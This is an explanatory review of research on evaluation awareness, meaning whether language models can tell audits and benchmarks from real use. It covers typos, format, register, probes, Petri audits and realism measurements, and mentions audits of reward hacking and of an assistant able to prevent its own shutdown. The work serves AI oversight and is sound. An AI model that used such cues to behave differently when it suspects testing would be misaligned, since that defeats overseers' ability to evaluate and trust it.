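Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private logs, so Williams and colleagues also predicted rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT from 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final answer to every conversation. The predicted rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

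In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models and 19 types of misbehaviour. The predicted and real rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That margin is wide, but the rates themselves varied by a factor of about ten thousand. WildChat prompts also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 about as often as real use did, although the original conversations long predate that model.

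For six types of misbehaviour connected with longer tasks and tools, the average prediction error was about 37 times as large as for the other types. WildChat has few such tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. The age of the log therefore seems to matter because people now ask for different things. A typo from 2023 looks like one from 2026, so a model couldn't detect from spelling that the user had left years ago. The researchers don't report running their test-or-real classifier on WildChat, so it isn't clear whether a model could detect this from the old topics.

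Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging the answers. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates synthetic conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. User-written prompts may therefore be unnecessary for ranking models, even if they help to predict how often a problem will occur. The researchers are unsure why the rankings agree so closely, but suggest that both methods may partly measure general quality.

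### Polished prompts and prompts that nobody typed

Tidy writing can lead to the opposite error of assuming that no user is present. Live users often spell correctly, as they did in most of the typed queries in *WaLLM*. They may also paste a passage from a textbook or ask another chatbot to write the prompt, and still need the answer.

This error occurred when GPT-5.2 classified 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, about 16,000 of the 300,000 in the sample. Williams and colleagues noticed that many came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A pasted exam question may have been proofread several times, but the student who pasted it is a live user and may hand in whatever the model writes.

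The figure covers only part of deployment, because the sample left out prompts from the API, business accounts and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI had also excluded data from its API customers' products when training InstructGPT. Neither project's data therefore shows what software-sent prompts look like, and chat logs are a poor substitute. WildChat contains automated traffic, and Zheng and colleagues found two groups of near-identical prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M that scripts may have submitted in batches.

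A person may be waiting for the reply even when software sends the prompt. A shop's website might put a customer's misspelled question inside a page of tidy instructions, so the prompt is mostly a programmer's work even though the customer is a live user. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls after a single typed request. By then, most of its input is code and program output, and any typo in the request is a tiny part of the text.

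In other cases, the model is deployed without a live user. Suppose a company's software sends 10,000 complaints to a model overnight, with instructions to mark the urgent ones. The instructions are spelled correctly and identical every time, much like those in a test. If the model treated them as a test and behaved differently, it could miss a report of a gas leak, and nobody would be reading along to catch the mistake.

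## What language models go by when they guess whether a user is real

A researcher could test whether a model treats typos as a sign of a real user by changing only the typos in a prompt. The researcher would give the model the invented request about a cover letter twice, once with "teh libary" and once with every error corrected, and each time ask how likely it is that a real user sent it. Repeating this with a few thousand logged prompts, and adding errors to an equal number of curated ones, would show how much the errors alone change the model's estimate.

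Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so the evidence is indirect. The tools for it already exist. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) used a program that inserts, deletes, replaces and swaps letters at three different rates. *perturber* (2026), a service that rewrites prompts while preserving their meaning, can add typos by rule or have a language model write them. But both projects look at how typos affect a model's answers. In one example from *perturber*, changing "of" to "off" in a question about precipitation changed the answer. Such results don't show what the model infers about the person who typed the prompt.

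Most of the related research asks whether a conversation came from a test or from deployment, which is slightly different from asking whether the user is real. A model could answer the first question correctly and still be wrong about the user, because software sends prompts in deployment too. Li and colleagues dropped a question that earlier researchers had asked models, because it assumed that every deployed conversation has a human user.

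### Chat messages rewritten in academic prose

The closest experiment is in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), which studied the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Devbunova trained a linear probe rather than asking the model anything. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. It learned to separate benchmark questions, which come from standard tests of language models, from the opening messages of ShareGPT conversations. Devbunova used 1,076 prompts of each kind, matched for length.

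Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then rewrote ShareGPT messages in an academic tone, in the format of a benchmark question, or both.

| Prompts | Share the probe classified as tests |
|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% |
| ShareGPT messages as users wrote them | 0.0% |
| The same, in an academic tone | about 0% |
| The same, in benchmark format | 94.5% |
| The same, in benchmark format and an academic tone | 88–91% |

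A language model writing academic prose will almost certainly correct spelling, capitals and punctuation, so the academic versions probably had few of these errors left. The probe still classified them as real use. Turning the same requests into multiple-choice questions or word problems made nearly all of them look like tests.

However, a probe learns whatever most easily separates its training examples, and here the format separated them almost perfectly, so training did little to make the probe sensitive to spelling. If all the training examples had been free-form messages, half of them tidy and half messy, it might have relied on typos instead.

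Devbunova trained a second probe on tests and real messages that each came in both formats. It classified only 7.2% of the benchmark-style ShareGPT messages as tests, so format now caused few such errors. The informal tests were opening lines from MuTual, a dataset of dialogues for testing reasoning, and the probe classified all of them correctly. However, these lines were shorter than the ShareGPT messages, so the probe may have learned to recognise short lines of dialogue. Running the academic rewrites through this second probe would be a better test of register, because the probe can't rely on format.

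Other work gives more reasons for caution about probes. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that two probes for the same idea agreed much less when built from different wordings than when built from different examples with the same wording. The probe in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) comes from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. In each pair, one prompt refers to a test and the other could come from a user asking for help. Matching the style helps isolate the idea of a test, but it means the probe can't show whether style matters.

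### The first measurements

Researchers have more often asked models directly where a text came from. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues released in 2024, includes a group of tasks called Stages. In these tasks, a model is given a short text and has to identify which stage of a model's training or use it came from, such as testing or deployment.

In *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, Pimpale, Giles and colleagues (2025) looked specifically at typos. They gathered 198 samples from benchmarks, public datasets, their own chats with Claude and the records of coding agents. Three of the researchers rated how real each sample looked, and models did the same in answer to 162 differently worded questions. For chats, the ratings from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated at about 0.6 with the researchers' ratings, which correlated with each other at only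 0.38 to 0.60.

A grader model then marked each sample for features such as typos, formality and multiple-choice options, and a regression estimated how well each feature predicted the models' ratings. In chats, multiple-choice options were the strongest predictor that a model would rate a sample as a test, while typos predicted a higher rating for realness. This seems to be the only published result that links typos to a model's stated guess.

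The result shows that typos and higher ratings go together, but not that typos caused the higher ratings. If most of the samples with typos were the researchers' own chats with Claude, the models could have recognised those chats by their subject or purpose, and typos would still have correlated with higher ratings. A similar problem arose in the same study with formal system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model. They appeared to be a strong sign of real use among coding agents but a sign of a test in chats. The researchers attributed this to their data, because they had produced the "real" coding samples themselves with a tool called Aider, and a formal system prompt happened to identify those samples.

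Their method also handles overlapping features badly. It forces the weights of weak predictors to zero, so when typos and informal tone occur together, it may keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. The researchers repeated the regression on 100 resampled versions of the data to see how stable the selection was, but resampling can't separate two features that nearly always occur together.

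In the comments on the report, Daniel Tan suggested that models might recognise tests by perplexity, because tests may be harder to predict than ordinary conversations. Typos also raise perplexity, so on this theory a typo should make a prompt look more like a test. The regression result is in the opposite direction, but it is too weak to rule out the theory.

The wording of the question also affects the model's guess. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, reported in another comment that he had shown Claude Sonnet 4 a random sample of 100 prompts from colleagues' use of the coding agent Claude Code. When he asked whether each one was meant to help a real user or to test the AI, the model answered "real" three times out of three for 94 of them. The model raised many more false alarms when the question introduced the person asking as an auditor looking for fake conversations.

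Needham, Edkins and colleagues followed in May 2025 with *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the best of its nine models reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents, which use tools to work through a task. Devbunova puts the comparable human figure at about 0.92.

Models guessed that a prompt was a test from its format, such as multiple-choice options or stiffly phrased questions, or from artificial input, such as made-up websites or overly simple variable names. They also recognised particular benchmarks from their training, or inferred from the context that someone was testing a certain ability. Sometimes they used the researchers' question itself as a clue, since real users seldom ask a chatbot whether it thinks they are real.

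### Why whole conversations can't isolate the user's spelling

Li and colleagues' EvalDetectBench updates this work with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from deployment. Twelve models tried to tell the two apart, with AUROCs ranging from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest of these models date from March 2026. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones, so current models may do better still.

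The researchers wrote or adapted 20 questions and searched for the combination of up to five that worked best for each of six models. The question containing the words "spontaneous phrasing, informal tone" was in the best combination for four of them. Only one question was in the best combination for more models, five of the six, and it seems to be the one about who benefits from the conversation.

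This may not show that models use informal writing to recognise real users, because the question also mentions "reactive follow-ups", meaning messages that respond to what the model has just written. Many of the tests in the collection consist of a single short question, so a model could answer correctly by noticing that there are no follow-ups. The search also rewards questions that complement each other, and a question can help a combination without being among the best on its own.

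Results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models, suggest that natural phrasing doesn't keep a model from recognizing a test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user in about 50 Petri audits of GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 classified 42% of the audits as tests when asked whether the conversation had arisen spontaneously, and 78% when asked whether it came from a benchmark or from real use. GPT-5.4 seems to have found many of these conversations natural enough but still concluded from something else that they were artificial.

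Sometimes models rely on an explicit statement in the prompt rather than on spelling. One transcript contains a request to build a spreadsheet for calculating profits, with a note that the final message will also be graded. Three models read the same text, with the same spelling, and disagreed about whether it was a test. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the note as decisive evidence that it was, while GPT-5.4 decided that the request was practical, reasoning that real work also gets reviewed.

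The chatbot's answers in a transcript also affect the classification. Li and colleagues collected real coding conversations with six models and had each model classify all of them. Which model wrote the answers explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, though it should have explained none because every conversation came from real use. All six models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like deployment.

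The differences could have come from the users, if people who choose Claude write differently from people who choose GPT. To check this, the researchers cut each conversation down to the user's first message and one answer. They kept the original answer in one version, and in the other the judge wrote its own answer to the same message before classifying the exchange. The scores in this table run from 0 for real use to 1 for a test.

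| Model the user had written to | With that model's answer | With the judge's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.569 | 0.488 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.679 | 0.434 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.698 | 0.390 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.702 | 0.406 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.710 | 0.407 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.717 | 0.406 |

The messages that people had sent to GPT-5.4 scored 0.717 with its answers and 0.406 with the judges' own answers. The users' typos were identical in both cases, so the answers caused the whole shift of 0.31. The order of the models also changed, as messages to Claude Opus 4.5 looked the least like tests with Claude's answers attached but the most like tests without them.

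With the judges' own answers, the six groups of user messages differed by only about 0.10. Typos could have a larger effect than this, because the six groups may all have contained about the same number of them. But the result does show that a difference of a few hundredths between messy and clean conversations would mean little unless the same model wrote the answers in both.

The effect remained when Li and colleagues deleted as many as nine messages from the end of each conversation and had the judge write new ones. The original model still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance. Older answers may therefore leave traces in a replayed conversation, even though GPT-5.2 couldn't tell OpenAI's replays from the originals.

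The collection's deployment half also includes 20 prompts from HH-RLHF that crowdworkers wrote to try to provoke harmful answers. A study of typos would need to count these as contractor-written.

### The reasons that small models give

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain their guesses about whether a text came from a test or from deployment. The study used 200 texts from the Stages tasks, 100 school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K and 100 prompts from WildChat. The models reasoned step by step about each text, and a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, assigned each explanation to one main category. It agreed with human annotators 93% of the time.

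| Model | Artificial input | Format of the task | Remembered benchmark | Inference about the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 52.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.5% | 35.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 51.5% | 38.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 32.0% | 28.0% | 17.5% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.0% | 30.5% | 5.5% | 10.5% |

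Format and artificial input together account for 90% to 96% of the explanations from the three models with fewer than 5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The share falls to 60% and 66% for the two largest models, which more often name a benchmark or work out what someone might be testing. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that models move from matching surface patterns to understanding context as they grow. Six models from three families are limited evidence for such a trend, but the direction is the same in both families with more than one size.

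No column in this table is about typos, and the method made one unlikely. The judge had seven categories to choose from, none of them for spelling or informal writing, so if a model had explained that "teh" looked like a human slip, the judge would have had to put the explanation in another category. The judge also recorded only the main reason, so a typo mentioned in passing would not have been recorded. The wording of the question also steered the models away from spelling, because it asked for "specific structural or semantic evidence", and a typo is not obviously either.

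Another problem with comparing GSM8K and WildChat is that they differ in both topic and tidiness. GSM8K contains arithmetic problems in tidy English, while WildChat contains requests for stories, code and Midjourney prompts, often in untidy English. A model that classified every arithmetic problem as a test and everything else as real would be right nearly every time without using typos. A model that used only typos would also do better than chance. Testing models on arithmetic problems that WildChat users typed, with and without errors, would separate the two explanations.

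The explanations that models give for their guesses may not be the true reasons, as Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge. A model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it made the guess. Likewise, a person who feels that a message "sounds human" may afterwards point to its subject, because the subject is easier to name than the rhythm.

Singh and Chaudhary partly avoided this by estimating how much each token pushed the two Phi-3 models towards one answer or the other. In Phi-3 Mini, the most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total effect, and many of them were markers of multiple-choice options or stiff, formal phrases. In the larger Phi-3 Medium, the top 5% accounted for about 45%, so its guesses depended on more of the text.

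But a language model wrote the 300 prompts for this analysis. In one of the "real" examples, a developer at WanderLog, a travel diary company, explains at some length that the team needs to extract a city from a user's post. The matching test prompt is a request for a city name from a record about "Exampleville". Both prompts are correctly spelled, so the analysis could detect the effect of an implausible name but hardly that of a typo.

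The study's best evidence comes from 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as tests. Singh and Chaudhary had another model rewrite them as workplace messages or emails, with believable names and no testing language but the same data and task. The rewriting instructions didn't mention typos, yet the rewrites changed the classification from test to real use in 39% to 59.5% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers also adjusted the models' internal activity to suppress the idea of a test, the average share of prompts reclassified as real use rose from 48% to about 70%.

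These models can therefore misclassify a test as real use even if it contains no deliberate typos. But the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of register, because rewriting a prompt as a message to a colleague probably makes it more casual as well as more specific.

### Realistic code and realistic users

Anthropic has tried to make Petri's audits look less like tests. *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes between clues that come from the task and clues that come from the surroundings. An audit that gives a model secret information and an opportunity to misuse it is suspicious because of the task, and removing the opportunity would defeat the audit's purpose. Contradictory tool results and implausible user behavior come from the surroundings and can be fixed.

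Anthropic rewrote the instructions behind the audits to include specific names and places and to make opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious. It also added a classifier that sends unrealistic messages back for rewriting before the tested model sees them. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. A reduction of that size would take a model from 20 audits in 100 to between 10 and 11. Correcting the user's behaviour may have included making the messages sound more natural, but the changes Anthropic describes concern the scenario far more than the typing.

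To measure realism, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Petri audit beside a real conversation and asked which was more likely to be the test. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model mistook the audit for the real conversation, so 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. They preferred this to asking about one conversation at a time because Sonnet 4.5 sometimes very confidently rated real Claude Code sessions as tests.

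The audits tested for reward hacking, or getting a good result by cheating. The user asked for a bug fix and forbade changes to the tests, but one test was impossible to pass honestly. In the standard version, the auditor, the model running the audit, invented the system prompt, tools and code, and the average win rate was 4.6%. The average rose to 32.8% when the auditor could copy or adapt system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real software.

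The auditor played the user in both versions, so better-placed typos probably explain little of the improvement. The more realistic audits didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated, although the researchers consider this only a preliminary check.

Kissane and colleagues also examined Sonnet 4.5's reasoning when it correctly picked out the audit in one of the scenarios. They searched for four complaints: the conversation was too clean, the user behaved unrealistically, the pressure on the model seemed artificial, and the tools gave inconsistent results. The "too clean" complaint became much less common once the auditor had real codebases, which suggests that it was mostly about overly neat code and surroundings rather than spelling. Complaints about unrealistic users also became less common. These resemble the human annotators' objection in *TRACER* that simulated customers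 were too cooperative.

Realistic surroundings helped little when the task itself was suspicious. In one audit, a coding assistant learned that it was about to be shut down and had the chance to prevent it. Even with real system prompts, tools and codebases, the win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail without them raised it to 15.0%, and adding them to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%.

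Harmful subject matter can also make real users' conversations look like tests to a model. Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of real conversations as if one of them were a test. It rated WildChat conversations with harmful requests the least realistic, conversations with people in unusual or vulnerable situations somewhat more realistic, and Claude Code sessions the most realistic. Real users wrote the harmful WildChat requests, and any typos in them didn't outweigh the subject. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, and Devbunova's probes on the small Llama model classified none of the harmful requests from two safety benchmarks as tests. Models evidently differ in which features they treat as signs of a test, so a finding about typos in one model may not apply to another.

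Models made most of these judgments when asked directly. When Kissane and colleagues gave harmful opening messages from WildChat to Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 without asking about tests, the models mentioned that they might be in a test in only about 1% of cases. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming, where the scenario itself is strange. In an ordinary chat, a model may never consider whether the user is real, in which case typos can't affect its guess. A model may also suspect a test without saying so, so the 1% is a minimum.

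Kissane and colleagues also tried to improve only the user's messages. For audits of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, they gave the auditor a file of real messages from vulnerable WildChat users to use as inspiration. The judge saw only the first user message from each conversation, so realistic code couldn't influence its judgment. The examples did not substantially improve the results. The auditor may have copied the messages' subjects but not their style, much as the models in earlier experiments returned to standard capitalization after reading a message in lowercase.

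A companion study, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, solved that part of the problem. Its researchers started from base models rather than assistants, as UserLM's developers had. They trained some on user prompts and showed others many examples. The resulting messages were hard to tell from real WildChat prompts and much more convincing than Claude Haiku 4.5's. When the researchers gave a Petri auditor one of these generators as a tool, the judge found the first user message of each audit more realistic, but not the transcript as a whole.

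This is the strongest evidence so far on how much the user's writing matters. The generator changed the subject of a message as well as its style, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from typos. But if an opening message that is realistic in every respect doesn't make a long audit more convincing, its spelling alone is unlikely to. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* therefore recommends working on an audit's structure and scenario before its individual messages.

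A single short prompt has no codebase, no earlier answers and perhaps no recognisable scenario, so a model has only the request and its wording to judge whether the user is real. Anyone could send "whats a good name for a cat", so the missing apostrophe may matter more there than it would in an hour-long coding session.
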